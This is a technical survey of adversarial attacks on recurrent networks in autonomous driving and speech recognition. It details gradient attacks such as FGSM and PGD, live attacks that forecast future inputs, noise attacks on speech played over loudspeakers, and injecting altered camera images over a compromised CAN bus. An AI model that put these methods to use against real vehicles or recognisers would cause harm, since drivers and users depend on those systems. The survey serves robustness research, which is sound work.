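# Adversarial robustness of recurrent neural networks in autonomous driving and other real-time control

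## Recurrent networks in real-time control and how small input changes mislead them

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries an internal memory from each element to the next. Engineers use these networks when measurements arrive continuously and outputs are needed before the sequence ends, for example to choose a steering angle from video or to estimate hour by hour whether a hospital patient is likely to die. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model's outputs stay acceptable when someone deliberately makes small changes to its inputs. Much of the research on it concerns models that classify each image independently. In a recurrent network, an altered input can also affect later outputs because it changes the memory used to compute them.

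### The control loop

A real-time controller works in a loop. A sensor measures the world, a model turns the measurement into a command, and an actuator carries out the command, changing what the sensor measures next. In a lane-keeping car, the camera supplies an image, the model computes a steering angle, and a motor turns the wheels, so the next image shows the road from a slightly different position. The model has to produce its output before that image arrives, and nobody can take back a command once the motor has executed it.

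Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trace the practice of mapping camera images directly to steering commands back to ALVINN, an early network, and to PilotNet, which learned from human drivers and controlled a car on real roads. Newer systems more often output a planned path and leave the steering to a separate controller, but the control loop is the same.

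An attacker can use printed images to change the scene in front of the camera, or use access to the car's software to change individual pixel values before they reach the model. The standard attack formulas assume the second kind of access, which is much harder to obtain.

### Hidden state, gates and windows

Joe, Shin and Hamm (2022), in *Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models*, write a recurrent network as a pair of functions:

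h(t+1) = g(x(t), h(t))

y(t) = f(x(t), h(t))

Here x(t) is the input at time step t, y(t) is the output, and h(t) is the hidden state, the vector that stores the network's memory. Training sets the parameters of f and g. The input x(t) affects the current output through f. It also affects the next hidden state through g, and therefore every later output.

In the simplest design, g takes a weighted sum of the new input and the old state and squashes the result into a fixed range. Such a unit replaces its contents at every step, and it is difficult to train it to retain anything for long. Two designs address this problem with learned gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step and multiplies into a signal. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) compares the two designs.

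The LSTM (long short-term memory) has a separate memory cell. A forget gate scales the old contents of the cell, an input gate scales the new content, and their sum becomes the cell's new value. An output gate then sets how much of the cell the rest of the network receives. The GRU (gated recurrent unit) has no separate cell. Its update gate blends the old state with a newly computed candidate, giving the candidate more weight as the gate's value rises from 0 to 1. A reset gate controls how much of the old state goes into computing the candidate.

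Both designs keep existing content and add to it, which lets them hold a feature, or an attacker's contribution, over many steps. The gates also depend on the current input, so changing the input can alter both how much of the past the network retains and what it adds.

The alternative is a sliding-window model, which computes each output from a fixed number of recent inputs. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, call a recurrent model stable if, given the same input, each update shrinks the distance between any two hidden states to at most λ times its previous value, for some fixed λ below 1. They proved that a sliding-window model with a long enough window can reproduce the outputs of a stable model to any desired accuracy, so the boundary between the two types is not sharp. In their experiments on language and music, ordinary training always produced models that were unstable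 by this definition. Retraining under a stability constraint barely affected the performance of simple recurrent networks but made LSTMs worse at language modelling, where perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 95.7 to 113.2 on one text collection.

Miller and Hardt also found that nominally unstable models often behave stably on ordinary data. This is little reassurance about security, because an attacker chooses unusual inputs.

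### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

An adversarial perturbation is the change δ(t) that an attacker adds to the input x(t). According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018), Szegedy and colleagues first showed that changes almost invisible to people could make an image classifier give a wrong label with high confidence, and that the same altered image often fooled several networks.

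The perturbation must be limited, or the attacker could simply replace the input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express the limit as a set of allowed perturbations. The usual set allows each input value to change by at most ε, the attacker's budget. Joe and colleagues apply this limit separately at each time step, so an attacker with a budget of 0.05 can shift every pixel by up to 0.05 in every image of the stream. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.05 is about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image.

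This kind of budget describes an attacker who can rewrite data inside the car, but it describes a printed patch poorly because the patch changes a few pixels by a lot and leaves the rest unchanged.

Studies also differ in what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes three levels:

- In a white-box attack the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. NIST gives the main reason for studying so generous an assumption as testing against the worst case.
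- In a black-box attack the attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most send queries and read the answers.
- Grey-box attacks lie between these. The attacker might know the architecture and lack the parameters, for instance, or have data similar to the training set.

Akhtar and Mian classify an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters as black-box, while NIST would call the same attacker grey-box. A study's label matters less than what the attacker knew. For a stream, that includes whether the attacker knew inputs that had not yet arrived, which the three levels don't cover.

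### Computing a perturbation

Given the parameters, an attacker can calculate which way to move each input value. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The loss L measures how wrong the model's output is when its parameters are θ, its input is x and the correct answer is y. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes as each input value increases. FGSM uses only the sign of each rate and moves every input value by the full budget ε in the direction that should increase the loss. With ε = 0.25 on images of handwritten digits, it raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

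Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect as the sum of many small contributions. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average magnitude m. An attacker who moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε·m·n. This shift grows with n, even though no single input changes by more than ε. Random noise with mean zero shifts the sum by zero on average. Goodfellow and colleagues listed LSTMs among the designs that are deliberately made nearly linear so that they are easier to train, and argued that this near-linearity also makes them vulnerable to this kind of attack.

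A single step relies on the gradient at the starting point, which becomes a poor guide further away. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₖ, y)))

The index k counts rounds of calculation, not time steps in the stream. The step size is α, and Π moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed value. FGSM is a single round with a step size of ε. An attacker who wants a particular output, such as a hard left turn, computes the loss against that target and takes steps that decrease it instead of increasing it.

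Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They therefore conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would do little better. The conjecture is based on image classifiers and does not address sequences. FGSM and PGD are both still standard, and *MetAdv* (2025), a closed-loop test platform for driving systems, includes them among its 23 digital attacks.

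With a recurrent network the gradient has to run through the memory. The trick is to unfold the loop. Over a finite number of steps a recurrent network computes the same thing as an ordinary layered network with one copy of g and f per step, a point that the tutorial *Fundamentals of Recurrent Neural Network (RNN) and Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) Network* (2018) uses to explain how training works. The chain rule then applies from the last step backwards. If L is the sum of the losses at all steps, and L(t) the loss at step t alone, then

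dL/dx(t) = ∂L(t)/∂x(t) + dL/dh(t+1) · ∂h(t+1)/∂x(t)

dL/dh(t) = ∂L(t)/∂h(t) + dL/dh(t+1) · ∂h(t+1)/∂h(t)

In the first line, the first term is the immediate harm from a change to x(t), and the second is the later harm it does through the hidden state. An attack that uses only the first term ignores the network's memory. The recursion in the other line supplies the second term by multiplying one factor ∂h(i+1)/∂h(i) for each step between the change and its effect. *Recurrent neural networks* (Zucchet and Orvieto, 2024) explains that this product shrinks exponentially when the factors stay safely below 1 in size and can grow exponentially when some exceed 1. The paper is concerned with training, where vanishing gradients mean that a network fails to learn from distant events, but the same product also measures how long an attacker's perturbation keeps working.

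The attacker's calculation starts from the end of the sequence, which is a serious obstacle on a live stream, though not on a recording. During a live stream, the attacker cannot change past inputs or see future ones, so they have to forecast the future inputs or do without them.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) extended these methods from feedforward networks, which have no loops, to recurrent ones in an early paper, *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*. They unfolded an LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and used its gradients to choose replacement words. Changing about 9 words per review, out of an average of 71, reversed the network's classification of all 2,000 training reviews. Replacing "I" with "Excellent" in a negative review that began "I wouldn't rent this one" made the network classify it as positive.

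A smaller experiment in the same paper is more relevant to control. Papernot and colleagues used a recurrent network that mapped ten-step input sequences to ten-step output sequences. By changing one input value at step 4 and another at step 6, they altered chosen outputs at steps 5 and 8, so the errors appeared after the changes that caused them. However, they had built such delays into the synthetic training data, and they reported only one example without measuring how often the attack worked. In both experiments, the attacker knew all the network's parameters and had the entire input sequence in advance. The paper showed that memory alone does not protect a network, but left open whether anyone could mount such an attack on a running system.

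### A worked example

The arithmetic of accumulation is visible in a network whose hidden state is one number:

h(t+1) = 0.9·h(t) + x(t)

Suppose an attacker adds 0.05 to x at every step. Because the rule is linear, the resulting shift in h follows the same rule, starting from zero. The shift is 0.05 after one step and 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.095 after two. After n steps it is 0.05·(1 − 0.9ⁿ)/(1 − 0.9), which is about 0.44 at n = 20 and approaches 0.5, ten times the perturbation added at each step.

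If the sign of the 0.05 instead depends on a coin toss at each step, as it might with a noisy sensor, the average shift is zero and its standard deviation settles at 0.05/√(1 − 0.81), about 0.11. Each individual change is as large as before, but the state typically moves less than a quarter as far because successive changes partly cancel.

FGSM would produce the constant push automatically. If the goal is to raise h at some later time, the gradient with respect to every earlier input is a power of 0.9, which is always positive, so the method adds the full 0.05 to each one. The controller's memory filters out random noise but accumulates a constant push. An engineer who tests it by adding random noise of realistic size will measure something near 0.11 and may wrongly conclude that the memory filters out all disturbances.

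How far the push accumulates depends on the retention factor. The last column below uses Miller and Hardt's formula to give a window length that matches the full recurrence to within 0.01 when inputs are no larger than 1.

| Retention factor | Shift after 20 steps, constant push of 0.05 | Limit of that shift | Standard deviation, random signs | Window needed (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 8 |
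| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 5.0 | 0.35 | 917 |

A longer memory helps an attacker who can keep altering the input for long enough. With a factor of 0.5, the attacker gains little over the coin toss. With 0.99, the gain is fourteenfold but takes hundreds of steps to build up. For a car that takes twenty images a second, that is ten seconds or more of driving.

A sliding window by itself gives little protection during an attack. A model that applied the same weights to the last 20 inputs would shift by 0.44 under the constant push, nearly as much as the recurrent model ever does. But the sliding-window model recovers fully within 20 steps of the attack ending, because its window then holds no altered inputs. The recurrent state still carries 12% of the shift it had when the attack stopped.

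Zucchet and Orvieto analyse this same recurrence with a general retention factor λ, and their formula covers the cases between a constant push and a coin toss. The mean square of the state is

E[h²] = (R(0) + 2·Σ λ^Δ · R(Δ)) / (1 − λ²)

where R(Δ) is the average product of two inputs that lie Δ steps apart, and the sum runs over all Δ from 1 upwards. Putting the perturbation in place of the input gives its effect on the state. For coin tosses every term except R(0) is zero, and the square root comes to 0.11. For the constant push all the terms equal 0.05², and the square root is 0.5. A disturbance that keeps its sign for a second or two, such as glare or an object that stays in view, falls in between.

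An actual LSTM differs from the example in ways that both help and hinder an attacker. Its forget gate replaces the fixed 0.9 with a value that changes from step to step and that the attacker can influence. Squashing functions limit how much new content any one step can add. But a camera image has thousands of pixels, so the push at each step is already a sum over many pixels, the ε·m·n that Goodfellow and colleagues described, before the memory adds up the steps.

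### Recorded inputs and live loops

A shifted hidden state does damage only if it changes a command and the command changes what the vehicle does. Researchers test for this in two ways. In an open-loop test, they feed the model a recording with and without the perturbation and compare its outputs, which have no effect on the rest of the recording. In a closed-loop test, usually in a simulator, the model's commands control the vehicle and so affect the next input.

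In a closed loop, the car's position carries past errors forward, even if the model has no hidden state. A small constant error in the steering angle, for example, moves the car further and further sideways. But the camera then records the drift, and a sound model steers back. Feedback can enlarge an error or cancel it, and an open-loop test cannot show which will happen. Guan and colleagues give a reason to expect errors to grow in some cases. A model that learned by imitating good drivers is trained on few examples of the positions those drivers avoid, so its own mistakes can compound once something pushes it off course.

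There is also evidence that the rest of a driving system can cancel the effects of an attack. Wang and colleagues examined attacks that made an object detector miss its targets more than 70% of the time. In a complete driving system, with tracking, planning and control after the detector, attacks that strong could still fail to change how the car drove. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites this result as a reason for closed-loop tests on hardware.

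Open-loop scores can also make a model look better than it is. Guan and colleagues cite work showing that some driving models score well on recordings by relying on the car's own speed and motion and making little use of the cameras. Such a model would look robust to altered images because it hardly uses them. Closed-loop results have limits too, since they depend on the simulator's physics, the controller and chance events in the scenario, and a simulator may not match real driving conditions.

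"Attack success rate" means different things for recorded data and in a simulator. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested driving models that take written instructions along with camera images, and corrupted the spelling and capitalization of the instructions. On 195 recorded samples, the attacker could try many corruptions, and the attack counted as successful if any one of them worked. In the simulator, on 50 driving clips, the attacker got one random corruption per step, because there is no time to search while a car is running.

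Even an undisturbed simulated drive strays from the reference path, so their rule for success subtracts that deviation and requires the excess to average above a threshold over a run of consecutive steps. A single bad step could be noise, while an average over the whole drive would dilute a failure that builds up late. By that measure, random corruption changed the path in up to 72% of simulated drives. This rate and an open-loop rate for the same model measure different things, so comparing them shows little about which setting is more dangerous.

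## Streamed speech commands: an attacker who has heard only the past

Most published attacks on sequence models start from a complete recording, which a live attacker does not have. Speech was an early test case for attacks that work without a complete recording, because speech recognisers process sound as it arrives and an attacker can add noise from a nearby loudspeaker.

### Attacks on a finished sequence

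Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, applied two attacks from image recognition to a convolutional network with no hidden state. The attacks were FGSM and the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD. Across 85 datasets of recorded time series, with ε = 0.1, FGSM reduced the network's accuracy by 43.2% on average and the iterative method by 56.89%.

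One dataset, from the car industry, contained series of 500 engine-noise measurements, which the network used to classify whether a subsystem had a certain fault. The attacks reduced accuracy on this dataset by 57.9% and 70.2%. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues considered an attacker who wants to hide an engine problem or pass an emissions test. That person may well have the complete file before it is classified, so it is reasonable to assume access to the whole sequence. The assumption fails for a monitor that runs while the car drives, because the attacker can no longer change the first measurement when the last one arrives.

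The same paper describes FGSM as fast enough to generate adversarial series in real time, but speed does not help if the calculation cannot start until the 500th measurement arrives. "Real-time" is still used to mean either that an attack is computed quickly or that it needs only past input. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2026) calls its attack on audio classifiers real-time because of its very low latency, but low latency alone does not show that the attack can work from only past audio.

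Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, attacked a recurrent victim. Their LSTMs forecast the next 10 daily share prices from the previous 241, or the next 24 hours of electricity use from the previous 168. At each future step such a model outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, draws a random value from that distribution, and takes the value as its next input. The random draws get in the way of the chain rule. Dang-Nhu and colleagues therefore wrote each draw as

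y = μ(h) + η·σ(h)

where h is the hidden state and η is random noise that does not depend on the input. With η held fixed, y varies smoothly with h, and the attacker can compute gradients through the entire forecast. A perturbation equivalent to changing one price by 1.6%, or a hundred prices by 0.16% each, was enough to make a trading strategy lose money.

The attacker needed the model's parameters and the freedom to change every input without affecting the true later prices. Someone with write access to the forecaster's database might have that freedom. A trader who manipulates the market lacks it, because most of the 241 prices are months old and trades that move today's price may also move tomorrow's. A live attacker also cannot choose a new perturbation for every forecast, because successive input windows overlap.

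A live attacker therefore cannot change past input or see future input. Often the attacker does not know what input a perturbation will be added to.

How much an attacker loses by not knowing future inputs depends on the network. Against a network as simple as h(t+1) = 0.9·h(t) + x(t), a constant push is best whatever the inputs are, so an attacker who observes nothing does as well as one who knows the whole sequence. Gates and squashing functions change this because they make the best direction depend on the surrounding inputs. Hearing the past then helps only to the extent that it improves the attacker's guess of that direction. If the guess is correct with probability p at each step, the average shift is 2p − 1 times what perfect knowledge would give, which is zero at p = 0.5 and half at p = 0.75.

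### When a whole-sequence test is an upper bound

The usual defence of whole-sequence tests is that they show the worst case. If a model withstands an attacker who knows everything, it should withstand one who knows less. For a recorded sequence x, a set S of permitted perturbations and a loss L,

L(x + δ_live) ≤ max L(x + δ), taken over all δ in S

where δ_live is any perturbation that a live attacker produces within the budget. The inequality holds because δ_live is itself a member of S. A certificate that bounds the right-hand side covers live attackers as well.

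However, PGD may not find the maximum on the right-hand side, so a live attacker with a better search can do more harm than PGD did. The inequality also assumes that both attackers have the same budget and measure of harm, and that the inputs come from a fixed recording. In a closed loop, the attack would change later inputs, and the maximum over one recording does not cover those changes.

A high score for a whole-sequence attack is also weak evidence that anyone could do the same damage live. Such scores can even rank two models in the wrong order. One model may fail only when the attacker coordinates early and late changes, while the other fails under a constant perturbation. The first could look worse on recordings, even though the second is easier to attack in use.

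### Imitating an offline attack

Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, built both constraints into the attack. Let d be the delay, in time steps, that the attacker needs for processing the input and emitting the perturbation. The perturbation r at step t is

r(t) = g(x(1), …, x(t−d−1)) for t > d+1, and 0 before that

A generator g uses the inputs up to time t to compute the perturbation for time t+d+1. A longer delay d leaves more of the start of the input unperturbed, and every later perturbation is based on older information.

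The longer an attacker listens before acting, the more of the command they know, but the less of it they can still alter. Gong and colleagues compromised by having the attacker plan from the start and revise the plan as more sound arrives.

They framed this as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. But the reward comes only after the command ends, and it gives little guidance about which earlier choices helped. So they used imitation instead, running an offline attack on more than 20,000 recordings and training a recurrent network to predict the attack's choices from partial input.

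The victim model classified one-second recordings into ten command words, such as "stop" and "left", with 88.7% accuracy. The attacker could add five bursts of noise, each 0.01 seconds long, and had to choose when to add them. The offline attack searched for good times by keeping a pool of 10 candidate solutions and recombining them over 75 rounds, favouring those that most reduced the victim's confidence in its original classification. This takes roughly 750 queries per recording but no knowledge of the victim's parameters, so it is a black-box attack in NIST's terms.

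The generator processed the sound in frames of 0.01 seconds, using convolutional layers followed by three LSTM layers. After each frame, it output a new estimate of the five best times to emit a burst. The attacker emitted each burst as soon as its estimated time had arrived or passed. In one example, the estimates settled only after half of the word had passed, when the attacker had already emitted three of the five bursts.

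At full amplitude, the live attack changed the victim's answer on up to 43.5% of recordings, compared with 90.5% for the best offline attack. The live attack reached 42.2% on recordings that were new to both the victim and the generator. Random noise did clearly worse. The bursts are audible, although Gong and colleagues compare them to the buzzing people are used to hearing from loudspeakers.

The unseen future seems to explain little of the gap between 43.5% and 90.5%. The live bursts missed the offline attack's times by 0.1135 seconds on average, and even with the complete recording as input, the generator's estimates missed by 0.1091 seconds. So most of the error came from poor imitation. The offline search is hard to imitate partly because its answer for the same recording can change with its random starting point. A better imitator might have come much closer to 90.5%.

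The experiment differs from real-time control in several ways. The victim was a convolutional network that gave one answer after the whole second of sound. A steering model outputs an angle for every image, so an attack on it has to work at particular moments, not just by the end. The victim also had no hidden state for the attacker to manipulate; it was the attacker that used an LSTM. Gong and colleagues added the bursts digitally, without modelling how sound changes as it travels through air. Joe and colleagues later compared the method with one that forecasts the inputs themselves.

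### Continuous speech

Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021), in *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, moved from single words to whole sentences. They wanted to protect conversations from being transcribed by nearby devices. A convolutional network takes the last two seconds of speech and outputs half a second of quiet noise, which a loudspeaker plays half a second later. The network needs 0.014 seconds per output, leaving the rest of the delay for recording and playback.

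Chiquier and colleagues considered it infeasible to forecast the speech itself, so they forecast the perturbation. They trained the generator g to maximise the average of

L(f(x(t) + g(x(t−r−d))), y(t))

over many recordings. Here x(t) is the signal up to time t, f is the recogniser, y(t) is the correct transcript, r is the length of the noise and d is the delay. The same two seconds of speech can continue in many ways, and the training rewards noise that does harm across the likely ones.

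The attack mainly targeted DeepSpeech, a recogniser with recurrent layers, and used its gradients during training. The table gives word error rates, which count wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken, so they can exceed 100%. The white noise in the table is as loud as the forecast noise. Adversarial training here means training the recogniser further on attacked speech. Chiquier and colleagues retrained their generator against each defence.

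| Attack | No defence | Denoiser | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 12.1 | 18.7 |
| White noise | 12.8 | 12.2 | 19.4 |
| PGD on past speech, played over later speech | 20.5 | 27.7 | 22.5 |
| Forecast noise | 80.2 | 47.0 | 52.5 |
| PGD on the whole recording | 100.9 | 28.0 | 82.8 |

PGD loses most of its effect when the attacker computes it on past speech and plays it over the speech that follows. The forecast noise remains mostly effective, partly because it adapts to the speaker. When Chiquier and colleagues played noise computed for one speaker over another's speech, the error rate dropped from 80.2% to 35.0%.

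In the denoiser column, the attack that used only past speech produced 47.0% errors, more than the 28.0% from PGD, which had the whole recording and was supposed to give an upper bound. Testing the denoiser with offline PGD alone would therefore have overstated its robustness.

Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, found the same thing with a newer target model, Wav2Vec 2.0, which is a transformer rather than a recurrent network. They also accounted for a difficulty specific to sound, which is that the attacker's noise covers the speech the attacker would like to hear next. Their attacker therefore listens to one to four seconds of clean speech and then disturbs a single three-second window. A recogniser transcribes the clean part, a language model predicts the next words, and a generator turns the audio and the text into noise.

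This attack raised the word error rate from 2.05% to 35.63% after one second of listening and with no delay. The error rate was 15.15% with the same generator without text, 17.37% with fixed noise prepared in advance, and 17.01% with PGD using the whole utterance.

The 35.63% is unrealistic for a live attack because the system takes about 0.6 seconds on average to produce its noise. With a half-second delay, the error rate after one second of listening was 16.26%, below the 19.57% for the generator without text. Averaged over all eight settings with a delay, the rates were 18.1% with text, 15.6% without it and 13.1% for the fixed noise. The experiment also scaled the noise to the loudness of speech that the attacker had not yet heard.

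It is also unclear whether the predicted words help because they are correct. When Xie and colleagues replaced the prediction with the victim's own transcript of the coming window, the attack became weaker in most settings. They conclude that the advantage comes from having any text input and does not require a correct forecast. The noise had almost no effect on Whisper, a recogniser of a different design, and Xie and colleagues did not test the noise over the air.

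An attacker who depends on past speech can do nothing in the opening seconds. *VSMask* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) faced the same problem in protecting live speech from voice cloning with noise forecast from past speech. A cloner needs only a short sample and could take it from the unprotected start, so *VSMask* covers the start with a fixed perturbation prepared in advance for that speaker.

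Other attacks use only sound prepared in advance. In *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), a fixed perturbation that protects speech from commercial recognisers succeeded 87.5% of the time on average in a real-time test and 69% over the air. In *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026), the attacker plays a sound of about one second before anyone speaks. Across 13 recognisers, this made the transcript begin with a phrase of the attacker's choice in 97.6% of digital trials, and the success rate over the air was 91.5%. To prepare the sound, the attacker needs full knowledge of the recogniser, which is easy to get for openly published models, but doesn't need to know what people will say.

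Some of these recognisers produce the transcript piece by piece, using the earlier pieces to choose the next. An error at the start can then spread through the whole transcript even after the sound that caused it has ended, because the transcript carries the attack's effect forward much as a hidden state would.

### Choosing which inputs to alter

A live attacker may also have to decide when to attack, since every alteration adds to the risk of detection. In *Online Adversarial Attacks*, Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues (2021) let the attacker alter up to k inputs in a stream of n. As each input arrives, the attacker estimates how much harm altering it would do, then either alters it or permanently loses the chance.

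This is a version of the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. Mladenovic and colleagues' method, VIRTUAL+, first lets a set number of inputs pass and lists their k highest values. It then selects any input whose value matches or beats the lowest on the list, replaces that lowest value with the new one, and stops after k selections.

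Suppose k = 2, the values arrive in the order 4, 7, 3, 5, 9, 6, 8, and the attacker lets the first three pass. The list then holds the two largest values so far, 7 and 4. The next value, 5, exceeds 4, so the attacker alters that input and the list becomes 7 and 5. The 9 exceeds 5, so the attacker alters that input too, which uses up the budget. The total is 14, while an attacker with hindsight would have taken the 9 and the 8 for 17. For long streams in random order, Mladenovic and colleagues proved that the expected total is at least 42.7% of the hindsight total when k = 2, and at least 47.7% when k = 4.

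These guarantees assume that the attacker knows the true values. An attacker without access to the victim has to estimate them on a substitute model. If each input in the true top k has a probability of at least γ of also being in the estimated top k, the guarantee remains at least γ times its original value.

In practice the method did much better than its guarantee. Mladenovic and colleagues tested it on small photographs with k = 1,000, computing FGSM perturbations on a substitute model. The attacks fooled the victim classifier 59.2% of the time on randomly chosen images, 85.2% on images chosen by VIRTUAL+, and 86.5% on the best choice of images in hindsight. On classifiers hardened by adversarial training, the rates were 32.5%, 91.7% and 97.2%. Hardening made random attacks less successful but attacks on images chosen by VIRTUAL+ more successful, apparently because the substitute's loss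 was a more reliable guide to which attacks would succeed. A classifier that resists most attacks on average can therefore still be vulnerable on a minority of inputs, which an attacker can identify as they arrive.

To prepare Gong's method, an offline attack queries the victim model hundreds of times about one recording. Once trained, the generator processes each command only once, and the attacker cannot take back a burst. Mladenovic and colleagues object that the method needs several passes through the data, which a live stream does not allow, but this is true only of the preparation.

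The paper's threat model has gaps when applied to control. The paper gives the example of someone who intercepts data between a car's sensors and its controller, but its experiments used image classifiers without memory on images in random order. Images from a moving car arrive in sequence, so the attacker might spend the whole waiting period on an easy stretch of road. The attacker also sees each input in full before altering it, which is possible inside the data path but not with a loudspeaker. Finally, the method adds up the values of the chosen inputs as if they were independent, but in a recurrent network the harm from one alteration depends on what earlier ones have left in the hidden state.

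## Steering from video: an attacker who forecasts the next camera images

A model that steers from video outputs a steering angle for every camera image, so an attacker must perturb each image before the later ones exist. The researchers who first attacked steering models avoided this problem by choosing models that process one image at a time. In 2022, Joe and colleagues studied attacks on recurrent models, with an attacker who forecasts the coming images and uses the forecast to plan perturbations.

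### Steering models without memory

Much of this research uses recordings that Udacity, an online education company, published for a contest to predict a human driver's steering angle from the car's centre camera. In *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019), Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues used them for what they describe as the first attacks on steering-angle prediction. They assumed the attacker had taken over one of the car's electronic control units. These units communicate over an internal network, the CAN bus, which does not authenticate senders, so a compromised unit can send altered images as if they came from the camera.

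An attacker who knew all the parameters of a convolutional model raised its squared error on 100 images by a median factor of 2.4 and a worst-case factor of 69. These factors are large partly because the errors were tiny before the attack. In the published example, the attack moves the steering angle from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees.

They also forced two models to choose a given direction from left, straight and right. For one model, a change averaging about one brightness step in 255 was enough on every test image. The other needed changes of up to half the brightness range, which are no longer small. Computing the changes took about 5 seconds per image for the first model and 25 for the second, far too long for a moving car.

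Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, tried five attacks on three convolutional models. They counted an attack as successful if it moved the steering output by more than 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. An iterative version of FGSM succeeded 36% of the time on average, and the other four attacks averaged 98%. Two of these four add one fixed perturbation to every image. The attacker computes it in advance, so it causes no measurable delay in the car, and both attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time. Perturbations computed on one model and applied to another succeeded 4% of the time on average, although one combination reached 30%.

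Deng and colleagues' models would have ranked sixth to eighth in the Udacity contest. The team left out the top three entries, which all took video as input and had sequence-to-sequence designs, because they said existing attacks and defences did not apply to them. They also left models that combine convolutional and recurrent layers for later work, and suggested that such models might be harder to attack.

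The stated reason is only partly right. Papernot and colleagues had already computed gradients through an unfolded recurrent network in 2016, so an attack on a complete recording was possible. But nobody had yet worked out how to attack a steering model while the later images were still unknown.

Leaving out recurrent models was a gap, because engineers had good reasons to use them for steering. *Deep Steering* (2017) criticizes models such as PilotNet for predicting each angle independently, although driving depends on what the vehicle was doing a moment ago. Its model uses LSTM layers to account for this, and it predicted the wheel angle more accurately than the earlier models on about six hours of Udacity driving.

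### Present and future loss

Joe and colleagues let the attacker choose a target output a(i) for every time step i, such as a hard left turn now and a hard right turn later. The loss ℓ(i) measures how far the victim's output is from that target, so the attacker wants to make it small:

ℓ(i) = D(f(x(i) + δ(i), h(i)), a(i))

h(i+1) = g(x(i) + δ(i), h(i))

Here D is a measure of distance, and f and g are the victim's output and memory functions. The attacker looks for perturbations that minimise ℓ(1) + ℓ(2) + … + ℓ(T) over a sequence of T steps and change no input value by more than ε at any step.

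A live attacker at step t can no longer affect the earlier losses, which leaves

ℓ(t) + [ℓ(t+1) + … + ℓ(T)]

The attacker can calculate ℓ(t) from the current image. The terms in the brackets also depend on δ(t), through the hidden state, but they involve images that have not arrived.

A greedy attack minimises ℓ(t) and ignores the terms in brackets. It takes little compute and needs no forecast, but it can fail completely. Suppose the recurrence is h(t+1) = 0.9·h(t) + x(t) and the output is the state itself, y(t) = h(t). The present output then depends only on earlier inputs, so the gradient of the present loss with respect to x(t) is zero and the greedy attacker changes nothing. An attacker who looks one step ahead can raise y(t+1) by raising x(t). With ε = 0.05, this attacker shifts the output by 0.5·(1 − 0.9⁹), or about 0.3, in nine steps.

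A greedy attack can also move the output in the wrong direction. Suppose the output is y(t) = h(t) − 0.2·x(t) and the attacker wants to raise it. Lowering x(t) by 0.05 raises the present output by 0.01, so a greedy attacker does this at every step. But each reduction also lowers later values of the memory h, and after nine steps the output is about 0.3 lower than it would have been without an attack. An attacker who looks one step ahead raises x(t) instead, because its combined effect on y(t) and y(t+1) is −0.2 + 1 = 0.8, which is positive.

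If the output were h(t) + 0.2·x(t), the greedy attacker and the one who looks ahead would choose the same perturbation. How much looking ahead helps therefore depends on whether a change that helps now also helps later. In an ordinary LSTM, the new input affects the output and the memory at the same step, so a greedy attack can achieve at least part of the effect of one that looks ahead.

### Forecasting the inputs

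At the other extreme from the greedy attack is the clairvoyant attack, which uses the true future inputs. Nobody can carry it out on a live stream, and Joe and colleagues use it as a reference for the best possible result. Their own method, the predictive attack, replaces the true future with a forecast. At each time step it works as follows:

1. A separate recurrent network, which the attacker has trained on similar recordings, forecasts the next K inputs from those that have arrived. K is the lookahead.
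2. The attacker runs a copy of the victim over the current input and the forecasts, starting from the victim's present hidden state, and adds up the losses.
3. PGD adjusts the perturbations for all K+1 inputs together, for up to 100 rounds, and keeps them within ε.
4. The attacker applies the perturbation for the current input, discards the others, and starts again when the next real input arrives.

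Control engineers use the same pattern to run chemical plants and vehicles, and call it model predictive control. They plan several steps ahead, carry out the first step, then plan again with new measurements.

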